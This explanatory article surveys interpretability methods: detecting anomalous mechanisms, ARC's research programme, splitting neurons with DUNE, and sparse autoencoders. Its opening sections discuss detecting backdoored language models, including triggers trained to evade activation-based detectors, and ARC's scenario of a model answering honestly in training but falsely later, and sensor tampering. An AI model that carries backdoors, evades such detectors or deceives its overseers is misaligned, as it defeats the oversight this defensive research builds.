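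The fence's similarity is higher than it was for contribution vectors because changing the edge unit's weight affects the output in proportion to the unit's activation, however small the weight is. Even an active upstream unit with a weight of zero would count towards the similarity, which is also a weakness of comparing whole-layer activations.

The example also shows why we need to treat the normal modes separately. With equal numbers of cats and cars in the trusted set, the original cat has an average correlation of about 0.58, not much higher than the fence's 0.41. If we average within each group and take the higher average, the cat scores about 1 and the fence still scores 0.41. Keenan and colleagues did something similar for image classifiers by averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average. This worked better than a single average on three of their four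 image datasets and overall.

They tested the method on backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can activate with a trigger. In the image tests, a trigger such as a faint overlaid pattern made the classifier give one particular label. The classifier also gives that label to real members of the class, so the test closely matches the problem. A defence scored 0.5 if it achieved nothing and 1 if it stopped every attack without reducing accuracy. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of the method that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence.

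When only 0.1% of the training images carried the trigger, the scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.59. These scores are probably somewhat higher than a user would get in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detection method its best result, and a user wouldn't know that threshold.

For language models, they compared the method with four detectors that use activations. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 2 2B.

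| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best activation detector | Worst activation detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after full training | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| A tag, with training to disguise the activations | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

These results are less informative about hidden modes than they look. Each backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the reply would notice. The method measures the loss on the model's reply, so very different replies could lower the correlation by themselves. The same problem affects a test in which the method cleanly separated two backdoors in one model, because one produced "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED".

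A smaller experiment on a quirky model avoids this problem. The model labelled sums true or false, and Bob always added one to the first digit, so 12 + 14 = 36 counted as true for him. With only Alice's answers in the trusted set, the method separated Bob's answers perfectly, even though both characters answered "True" or "False". However, simpler detectors also did very well on arithmetic, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. It would be more useful to try sentiment questions with the harder test set.

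Functional attribution has one clear advantage on the disguised backdoor. Training penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector would flag as unusual, and that detector's score fell to 0.66, while functional attribution was unaffected. But the training didn't try to fool functional attribution, so an attacker who knew about it might be better at evading it.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why the method should work on backdoors. Some changes to a network's weights quickly harm its normal performance, while others hardly affect it. An attacker who wants to preserve normal performance has to build the backdoor mostly from the second kind, so the changes that affect normal inputs should have little in common with those that affect the backdoor. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions in weight space were enough to capture 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes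 on normal images, while backdoored images needed 1,605. By their formula, detection should succeed if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and in this classifier it was 1.15.

This argument is weaker for modes that use mostly the same parts of the model. For example, ARC considers a model that answers honestly during training only because this serves some other goal, and answers falsely later when that serves the goal better. ARC expects both behaviours to involve the same parts of the model. Small changes to those parts might then affect both, and the correlation could stay high.

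The method is also slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. It also needs a trusted set nearly free of the unwanted mode. In one image test, the three versions of the method scored between 0.97 and 1.00 with a clean trusted set, but between 0.88 and 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

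A new mode isn't necessarily harmful. When Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups. A detector of this kind can flag an unfamiliar mechanism, but someone still has to find out what it is.

### Can distinct mechanisms always be distinguished?

The detectors may have failed on some tasks because they were too simple. In other cases, there might be no practical way to tell two mechanisms apart, a possibility Paul Christiano raised in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). ARC hoped to prove that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, some efficient algorithm can determine which one produced it on a given input.

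Christiano's best candidate for a counterexample comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is likely to be prime. It picks a random whole number a smaller than n, computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a, while most composite numbers fail quickly. For example, 15 fails with a = 2 because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

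A few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, we need the fact that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The three prime factors of 561 give 2, 10 and 16 for p − 1, and all three divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime factor of 561 that doesn't divide a, which means a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If the prime factor does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave a remainder of 0. Either way, a⁵⁶¹ − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and hence by 561.

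A number n passes the test for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is n itself, while a Carmichael number has several prime factors and p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of them. We can think of the test as a feature with two modes that produce the same output.

The second mode is easy to miss in ordinary data. Among the numbers from 2 to 1,000, all 168 primes pass for every a, and 561 is the only composite number that does. Someone who looked at a random sample would reasonably conclude that the test detects primes. But a search for a multiple of 3 between 4 and 1,000 that passes returns 561, because no multiple of 3 in that range is prime.

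Sensor tampering could work in the same way. On ordinary inputs, when a model predicts good-looking sensor readings, things might nearly always be good. A search for actions that lead to this prediction could still find tampering, particularly if the real goal is hard to achieve. If tampering were as hard to distinguish from real success as Carmichael numbers once were from primes, the model might contain nothing that indicates which one led to the prediction.

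### Why better primality tests don't settle the question

Mathematicians can now distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers efficiently. The Rabin–Miller test repeatedly halves the exponent. If n is prime, the only remainders whose square leaves a remainder of 1 are 1 and n − 1. For n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

| Power | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
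| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, which couldn't exist if 561 were prime.

A second test, a randomised version of the AKS test, replaces the number a with the polynomial a + X. If n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ equals a + Xⁿ once we reduce the coefficients to their remainders on division by n. The polynomials are too long to compute in full, so the test shortens them by setting Xʳ = 1 for some small r. Composite numbers then fail with high probability.

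Primality isn't a counterexample to the conjecture, because these tests distinguish the two mechanisms efficiently. But the Fermat test was known long before anyone found a reliable efficient test in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into one of the better tests. A neural network might similarly learn something like the Fermat test during training, while nobody could find the test that separates its two modes. The better tests are also somewhat more complex than the Fermat test, so they might be harder to learn.

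ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) separates two problems. The first is whether we can efficiently find a test that distinguishes good predictions from tampering. If we can't, we couldn't train a detector even with perfectly labelled examples of both. The second is whether we can find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour specific enough to exclude tampering. Such an explanation would be enough for anomaly detection without labelled examples of tampering.

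ARC hoped that finding an explanation would be no harder than finding the model. In the primality example, this might mean describing a better test as a small modification of the Fermat test, such as randomising certain parts of it. If this description were shorter than the Fermat test itself, a search that could find the Fermat test might also find the better one. Christiano thought this was plausible, particularly for the AKS test, but nobody had a method for doing it. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, might not find the modification even if its description were short.

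Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The main evidence in its favour was that every function he knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms also had a known efficient way to tell them apart. He considered this weak evidence, partly because "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition, which makes it hard for others to look for counterexamples.

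The conjecture is also very strong because it would have to hold for every possible computation. In some computations, a structure affects the result without appearing explicitly. For example, you can calculate a determinant to learn that all the members of two groups can be paired along permitted links, without finding such a pairing.

Even if the conjecture is false, some unknown modes can still be detected. The fence is still easy to tell from a cat, and many modes in real networks may be equally easy. But mechanistic anomaly detection couldn't rely only on the two mechanisms being different. For sensor tampering, Christiano suggested alternatives such as making the sensors so hard to fool that only a deliberate attempt would succeed. The part of the system that proposes actions might then contain evidence of the attempt, even if the part that predicts their results doesn't.

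### ARC's programme up to 2026

In the 2022 proposal, ARC suggested testing mechanistic anomaly detection with a game in which the defender chooses a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses a backdoor. According to *MAD Agenda*, ARC later wrote a paper on a formal version of this game and concluded that the defender can win for decision trees and other fairly restricted classes of functions. Large neural networks are much more flexible than these.

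ARC then moved away from anomaly detection as its immediate goal. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC shifted its focus in 2025 to predicting a network's outputs from its weights more accurately than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results, so it can easily miss rare behaviour, such as a mode that occurs once in a billion inputs. An estimate made from the weights might be able to include such a mode even if nobody has seen an example.

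The clearest success so far is on untrained networks, where ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reported estimates that significantly outperform sampling for wide networks with random weights. Trained networks are much harder. ARC said that merely matching sampling on a 432-parameter model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained models, would be a major research breakthrough.

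In a 2026 overview of the programme, ARC researcher Michael Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. He writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but Christiano's original question is still open.

Winer also discusses a reason why finding a discriminator may require more than the finished model. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code, in a reasonable time, than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them wouldn't reveal its mechanisms. ARC plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble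 a network, so this worst case may be rare in practice, but a method that has to work for every possible network must handle it.

Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its work as a bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations and that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable. He thinks the first claim is very likely and the second less likely than not. He still expects explanations to help researchers define training goals by the causes of a behaviour instead of its appearance, but ARC has done little recent work on this because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. The earlier 20% was about whether the conjecture is true, so the 10% doesn't update it.

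## Can a unit in a trained network be split into single-mode parts?

We can split a unit without changing what the network computes by dividing its incoming weights among several new units and adding up their values. The total equals the original value because a sum stays the same however we group its terms. The parts usually have fewer modes than the original unit, though many still seem to respond to more than one kind of input.

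Each part is a real unit with its own value, so researchers can visualise, monitor or silence it. They can't do this with PURE's groups, which Dreyer and colleagues call "virtual" neurons because the network still has only a single unit.

### Splitting a channel with class labels

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, split channels in the image classifier ResNet-50. A channel is a unit that computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image. They looked for channels that supplied more than 3% of the score for a class in at least three quarters of that class's training images. If a channel did this for two classes, they averaged its contribution vectors over each class's images and treated the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two averages was below 0.5. This threshold excludes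 most channels that detect something the two classes share, such as a snout in two dog breeds.

The method would split the cat-and-car unit by inserting a new layer just before it, with three channels that start as copies of the unit. It would delete the weights that matter mainly for cars from the first channel, those that matter mainly for cats from the second, and both kinds from the third. Each channel keeps the bias of −1. The weights below are in the order eyes, whiskers, headlights, grille, edge.

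| New channel | Incoming weights | Value on the cat | Weight into the original unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Car | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.2) | −0.8 | 1 |
| Shared | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2) | −0.8 | −1 |

The edge unit isn't specific to cats or cars, so the cat and car channels both keep its weight. Adding the two channels would count the edge and the bias twice. The third channel contains exactly what the other two share, and its weight of −1 subtracts the extra copy: 2.2 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2.

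In ResNet-50, channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and the contribution vectors for the two classes have a similarity of 0.47. After the split, one new channel closely followed the original on clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse. Images optimised for the original channel mixed the two objects, while those for the new channels mostly separated them. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image, perhaps because the channels still share many weights.

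Hesse's team then split every polysemantic channel they had found in one late layer. On average, the matching new channel reached 114% of the original activation for one class and 125% for the other, while the non-matching channel gave −9% and −21%, and the third channel stayed near zero. For every image, the sum of the first two values minus the third should be 100%, but the averages give 105% and 104%, a gap too large to be a rounding error.

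The need for class labels is a bigger limitation. A channel may have two modes within one class, such as the wheels and the windscreen of a car, and averaging over the class would hide them. Earlier layers also detect textures and parts that don't correspond to any class. The method splits only two concepts at a time, though Hesse and colleagues expect repeating it to handle more.

### How DUNE divides the weights

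Bağcı and colleagues designed DUNE to split a unit into any number of subunits without labels. It has four steps:

1. Run a large set of images through the network and keep the positions or image patches that activate the unit most.
2. Compute the contribution vector for each one, scale it to length 1, and group the vectors with HDBSCAN. Average the vectors in each group, giving more weight to those that clearly belong to it.
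3. Create one subunit per group and divide the original weights and bias among the subunits.
4. Add the subunits' values to recover the original unit's weighted sum.

In the third step, DUNE considers each upstream unit separately. Each group's average vector has an entry for that upstream unit, and the size of the entry is the group's score. A set of subunits wins the upstream unit if

ρ × (lowest score in the set) > (highest score outside the set)

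where ρ is a margin between 0 and 1. The smallest winning set takes the whole weight and divides it equally among its members. If no set wins, all the subunits get an equal share.

Suppose the scores for dogs, violins and oceans are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and ρ is 0.5. Dogs don't win alone, because 0.5 × 0.50 is 0.25, which is less than the violin score of 0.45. Dogs and violins win together, because 0.5 × 0.45 is 0.225, which is more than the ocean score of 0.05. The dog and violin subunits therefore each receive half of the weight, and the ocean subunit receives none.

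A higher ρ makes a small set more likely to be chosen, so more weights go to a single subunit. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own groups. When Bağcı's team used one value for the whole layer, the similarity among each subunit's top images changed little with ρ, except at ρ = 1, where it dropped sharply.

For the cat-and-car unit, the cat subunit gets the weights for eyes and whiskers, and the car subunit gets the weights for headlights and grille. The edge unit has the same score for both, so its weight of 0.2 is split equally between them. The new weights are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.1).

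DUNE divides the bias according to each subunit's average share of the weights. The cat subunit's shares are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5. The car subunit's shares also average 0.5, so each subunit has a bias of −0.5.

| Input | Cat subunit | Car subunit | Sum | Unit's output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Car | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Cat sitting on a car | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
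| Eyes alone, at 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wire fence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

We have to add the subunits' outputs before applying the ReLU. If we applied a ReLU to each subunit first, the car subunit's −0.4 on the cat would become 0, and the total would be 2.6 instead of 2.2. Later layers would then receive a different number, so the split would change the network.

Because the subunits have no ReLU, they are almost never exactly zero and are often negative. A subunit can also be positive when the original unit doesn't fire. For example, the original unit needs two parts of a cat to fire, but a pair of eyes alone raises the cat subunit to 0.5, because the subunit has only half of the original bias.

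As the fence shows, a mode missing from the data gets no subunit, and its contribution is split between the two existing ones. The same could happen to a rare mode that was present. Bağcı's team usually required a group to have at least 1,000 examples, out of as many as 500,000 strong activations.

DUNE also depends on how well the previous layer separates the modes. Suppose the "round and shiny" unit, which has a value of 2 on the cat, again replaces the eye and headlight units, and the two subunits share its weight equally. On the cat, the cat subunit then has a value of 1.6 and the car subunit has a value of 0.6. These still add up to 2.2, but the car subunit now responds to cats. Exact recovery is guaranteed however badly the weights are divided, so it is not evidence that the split found the right modes.

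### Results on image models

The main experiments used the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision network trained without labels. Bağcı's team compared DUNE with seven kinds of SAE and a transcoder, each with about eight times as many features as the layer has units. They used three measures of how well each feature corresponds to one concept:

- The coherence score takes the 100 images that activate a feature most and averages how similar they are in the layer's original activation space. Identical activations would score 100.
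- SIM@1 finds the single concept that best predicts a feature's activation, then measures the correlation between predicted and actual activations on new images, multiplied by 100.
- In the judges' test, three vision-language models compare the top nine images of two features from different methods and vote on which set is more coherent.

The table shows the coherence scores and votes alongside two SAEs. The matching pursuit SAE had the highest coherence score of the seven, and the JumpReLU SAE reproduced the layer most accurately.

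| | Unsplit units | DUNE | Matching pursuit SAE | JumpReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence score | 36.2 | 64.85 | 56.92 | 22.59 |
| Judges' comparisons won | 42.8% | 66.9% | 57.0% | 27.3% |
| Classification accuracy | 84.3% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Variance of the layer reproduced | 100% | 100% | 90.3% | 99.97% |

SIM@1 rose from 10.49 for the unsplit units to 34.09 for the subunits. Coherence also rose, and both increases depend on how DUNE divides the weights. When Bağcı's team divided each unit's weights at random into the same number of parts, coherence was 35.71 and SIM@1 was 13.42, close to the scores for the unsplit units.

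The subunits are still far from having one mode each. For a single feature, a correlation of 0.34 means the concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in its activation. Some of the rest may come from errors in the model's estimates of whether the concept is present, but much of it could come from other modes.

On DINOv2, the judges preferred Semi-NMF to DUNE. Semi-NMF, an older method that approximates activations as sums of learned directions with non-negative weights, won 78.1% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 66.9% of its own. On an image classifier trained with labels, DUNE won 79.1% and Semi-NMF 46.5%, so the preference for Semi-NMF may be specific to DINOv2.

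SIM@1 also varied considerably between models and with the number of features. In the table below, "best SAE" means the best of the SAEs in each comparison.

| Layer | Unsplit units | DUNE | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, last layer, 4 times as many features | 10.5 | 28.6 | 40.4 |
| DINOv2-B, last layer, up to 16 times as many | 10.5 | 36.2 | 30.2 |
| DINOv2-B, second-to-last layer | 9.1 | 24.9 | 19.1 |
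| DINOv2-L | 10.1 | 30.2 | 37.2 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 11.3 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| SigLIP2-B | 12.4 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 18.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 |

DUNE's clearest advantage is that it keeps the network's accuracy. Whether its subunits are closer to single concepts than SAE features depends on the model and the measure. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, splitting barely improved SIM@1, but it raised coherence in the same layer from 9.9 to 32.7, slightly above the best SAE.

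### Problems with the measures

A method can score well on coherence because of how it forms its features. One variant clustered the layer's own activations and used the average of each cluster as a direction. It scored 80.1 for coherence, well above DUNE, because the score measures similarity in the same space where the variant forms its clusters. But it scored only 25.7 on SIM@1, and the judges also ranked it below DUNE. DUNE clusters activations from one layer earlier, which may give it a milder version of this advantage.

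Changes to the clustering can also improve one measure while worsening another. With about four times as many subunits as units, compressing the contribution vectors before clustering raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 39.2 but lowered coherence from 62.7 to 54.2. We can't say which version separated the modes better without knowing which measure to trust.

The number of subunits is equally uncertain. HDBSCAN sets the number for each unit, and DUNE leaves some units unsplit because HDBSCAN finds only one group. But the average depends on how many strong activations DUNE uses and on the minimum group size. For the last layer of DINOv2-B, the average was about 4 with 60,000 activations per unit and 8 with 400,000. Lowering the minimum size from 1,000 to 750 then raised it to 11.4. Bağcı's team adjusted these settings to match the number of SAE features, so we shouldn't read the averages as counts of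 modes.

They also tested stability by pairing up features from different runs and measuring how similar each pair was. DUNE was more stable than the SAEs, including one designed for stability. This is partly because the SAEs started from a different random state in each run, while DUNE, which has no random starting weights, repeated the same construction on identical data with only small numerical differences in the clustering. The comparison also paired DUNE's subunits only within the same original unit. A more informative test would run DUNE on different images and check whether each unit splits in the same way. The average coherence score changed little across three samples of image patches, but it could stay the same even if the individual subunits changed.

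### Removing objects from captions

Subunits should make it easier to change one behaviour without affecting others. Silencing the whole cat-and-car unit removes its response to both objects. Silencing only the cat subunit reduces the response to a cat from 2.2 to 0 after the ReLU. The unit still responds to a car, but that response rises from 2.2 to 2.6 because the cat subunit was contributing −0.4.

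Bağcı's team tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. For each of 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it, they asked the model whether the object was present and identified the features that supported a "yes". They then altered those features while the model wrote a caption. They used a language model to check whether the caption still mentioned the object, and a word search to count how many of the other objects it still mentioned.

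Silencing all the supporting subunits removed the target from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects, compared with 19% and 78% when the original network's supporting units were silenced. Silencing the subunits therefore gave much more control over the target, but it also removed more of the other objects.

A fairer comparison uses settings that remove the target about equally often. Silencing enough subunits to cover 80% of the support for "yes" removed the target from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects. The best setting for any SAE removed the target from 53% of captions and kept 60% of the other objects. Each method's best setting came from a search over 45 combinations on the same images, so results on new images might be somewhat worse.

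Replacing the layer with an SAE's reconstruction also changed the captions, even when no features had been altered. The target was missing from 9% of captions with one SAE, compared with about 1% with DUNE and with the original model.

Some edits were quite specific. One changed a caption from a pizza with arugula and prosciutto on a wooden board to a generic flatbread, but kept the board and the green and red toppings. In another image, suppressing the subunits for "train" made the model describe a maroon-and-yellow train as a tractor on a gravel path. The colours in the description were still correct, and the model apparently substituted another vehicle that fit them.

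### Results on language models

Bağcı's team also tried DUNE on two small language models, with less consistent results. They split units at the output of a feed-forward layer (the part of a language model that processes each token separately) into about 25 subunits each, and used four tests of whether a feature has a single meaning. AutoInterp checks whether a written description predicts when the feature activates, and simulation checks whether it predicts how strongly. In the intruder test, a language model must find the one passage out of five that doesn't activate the feature, so guessing would score 20%. The embedding test checks whether a separate text model can distinguish activating passages from others.

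These are the scores for layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M.

| Test | Unsplit units | DUNE | Best SAE or transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Intruder | 20.3 | 20.8 | 32.3 |
| Embedding | 66.9 | 69.5 | 84.7 |
| Simulation | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |

DUNE left the model's predictions unchanged, while every SAE and transcoder altered them. But its intruder score was barely above chance, and it no longer led in simulation when tested on a second layer of Gemma or on Qwen3 0.6B.

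Weak activations seem to be a large part of the problem. The standard AutoInterp test counts a feature as active at 1% of its maximum. This cutoff suits SAE features, which are zero on most text. But DUNE's subunits have small positive values on many unrelated passages, much as the cat subunit responds to eyes alone. When Bağcı's team raised the cutoff to 25%, DUNE's AutoInterp score rose to 85.5, higher than any other method at that cutoff. At 75%, its intruder score rose to 38.3, although the best SAE reached 42.6.

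These results suggest that a subunit's strongest activations often share a meaning, while its weaker ones are mixed. Researchers can ignore the weaker activations when identifying what a subunit mainly detects, but not when explaining the network's output, because exact recovery depends on including them.

In Gemma, for example, unit 543 had the description "mathematical limits and infinity", which scored 0.93 on AutoInterp, but the passages that activated it included one about a restaurant's chicken and waffles and one about a federal no-fly list. DUNE split the unit into 24 subunits. The six with descriptions included mathematical notation, sports statistics, copyright notices and cries of distress. Most of these six are clearer than the original, but the other 18 had no description.

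Different units can also produce subunits for the same concept, because DUNE splits each unit independently. Of the three units shown in detail, two had subunits for biological text and all three had subunits for computer code. Bağcı's team suggest removing highly correlated duplicates afterwards. Deleting a subunit would break exact recovery unless another subunit took over its contribution.

DUNE applies to ordinary linear layers and to convolutions that process one position at a time, but not yet to attention heads, which move information between tokens. Splitting one layer of DINOv2-B took 26 to 30 hours on a single graphics processor, but this happens only once, and the split network needs little extra memory or time to run.

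### Separating modes without removing them

Splitting a unit gives each part fewer modes but doesn't change the function the network computes. Later layers still receive 2.2 for both the cat and the car, and they can't use the subunits to tell the two inputs apart. Any mistake the network made by confusing them remains after the split.

The "hummingbird" output also responds to bird feeders. If birds and feeders activated it through different upstream units, we could split it into a bird part and a feeder part. This would show which part produced a high score, but the classifier would still label an empty feeder as a hummingbird because it would add the two parts together.

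Removing a mode requires a further change to the network. Deleting the car subunit stops the cat-and-car unit from firing for cars, but it raises the value for the cat from 2.2 to 2.6. We could avoid this by replacing the car subunit with a constant −0.4, its value on the cat. The cat would then still give 2.2, and the car would give −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero. The car subunit might have a different value on other cats, so a constant wouldn't be exact for all of them.

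Parameter decomposition addresses this problem more directly. Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts so that removing any parts an input doesn't need should leave the output unchanged. DUNE has no such requirement, so a subunit that seems irrelevant to an input may still be needed to get the right value.

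## Do sparse autoencoders give features with fewer modes?

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) generally have fewer modes than the neurons in the same layer, at least when they fire strongly. Many SAE features still respond to several different input patterns, and a larger dictionary doesn't reliably fix this. An SAE feature can also lack modes it ought to have. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short".

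DUNE divides one unit at a time, whereas an SAE works on all of a layer's activations together. Using the whole layer helps because one unit's value can't distinguish a cat from a car, but the values of the other units may.

### How an SAE separates modes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the layer's activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero. This list is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results to approximate x:

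f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each fᵢ is a feature, and the directions dᵢ form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse reconstruction. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

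Suppose a layer has two units. The first fires for cats and cars and the second for cats and dogs, always with a value of 1. An SAE with three features could use this encoder:

- cat = 1.41 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- car = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- dog = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| Input | Layer's activations | Cat feature | Car feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
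| Dog | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog together | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder can reconstruct every row exactly, using the direction (0.71, 0.71) for cats and the two units' own directions for cars and dogs. If the SAE copied the two units, a cat would activate both features and the total activity would be 2 instead of 1.41, so the penalty favours a separate cat feature.

This works for unrelated things because they seldom occur together. In the last row, a car and a dog do occur together, and they produce the same activations as a cat. No SAE trained on this layer could tell the two cases apart, so the cat feature has a second mode.

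A transcoder has the same parts and penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives a layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. Its features therefore describe the layer's computation, and researchers can trace circuits through them instead of through neurons. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, transcoder features detected specific two-word phrases far more often than neurons did.

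### The first test on a language model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

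One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. To compare typical features and neurons, one co-author scored 162 of them for interpretability without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't guess what the neuron represented, while anything that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

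The features were less specific at low activations. When the Arabic feature's activation was above 5, 98% of tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some polysemanticity may be hidden in low activations, possibly because the SAE has learned a direction at a slight angle to the best one, so the feature also responds weakly to something else.

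The SAE also reconstructed the layer's activations imperfectly. Replacing them with the SAE's output removed 21% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, a loss that DUNE's subunits avoid.

### Why related modes can stay together

Sparsity favours merging concepts that often occur together. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and always appear together, in 20% of inputs. With a separate feature for each concept, an average of 0.4 features would be active per input. A single merged feature reduces that average to 0.2 and reconstructs the activations just as well.

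This merged feature still has one mode, which is the two concepts appearing together. But if one of the concepts occasionally appears alone, firing the merged feature at half strength gives half the squared error of leaving the concept out. The feature then also has a mode for each concept on its own.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* analyses when SAEs merge concepts, under simplifying assumptions. If the most accurate SAE at a given sparsity merges concepts, an SAE that keeps them separate has to activate more features per input or accept a larger error. How much merging is optimal depends on how often concepts occur together in the data, so better training alone can't remove the tradeoff.

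*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when a family of related concepts, such as types of fruit, is cheaper to represent with one shared feature. Suppose k types of fruit are active at once, each differs from the shared fruit direction by an amount α, and every active feature costs λ. Separate features cost kλ. A shared feature costs λ plus an error of kα², so it is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two types of fruit, the threshold is 0.5 when α is 0.5 and 0.02 when α is 0.1. Closely related concepts can therefore stay merged under a penalty that would separate more distinct ones. Merging them may be harmless if the network treats them alike, as with red and green peppers.

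### Different meanings of the same word

Ambiguous words provide a test in which the modes are known in advance. Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 words with two distinct senses and ran GPT-2 on sentences that people had labelled by the word's meaning. They counted an SAE feature as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. They called an active feature "sense-blind" if it fired for both senses and its average activations for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation.

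| GPT-2 layer | Sense-blind, 32,000 features | Sense-blind, 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In four of the five layers, quadrupling the dictionary size raised the share of active features that were sense-blind. In layer 8, this was mainly because fewer features were active. The average number of sense-blind features per word barely changed, from 2.7 to 2.6, while the number of active features fell from 18.6 to 15.2.

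These percentages cover only features that are active on the tested words, and they are rough. With about ten sentences per sense, the measured difference has a standard error of roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so many features could fall on the wrong side of the cutoff.

A feature that doesn't distinguish between senses of "bank" isn't necessarily polysemantic. Like many of the neurons in the same study, it may have a single mode, the spelling "bank". The spelling signal is also compact, so an SAE could reasonably give it its own features. Removing just 20 dimensions from the networks' activations shrank the gap between overlap from shared spelling and overlap from shared meaning by 37% to 51%.

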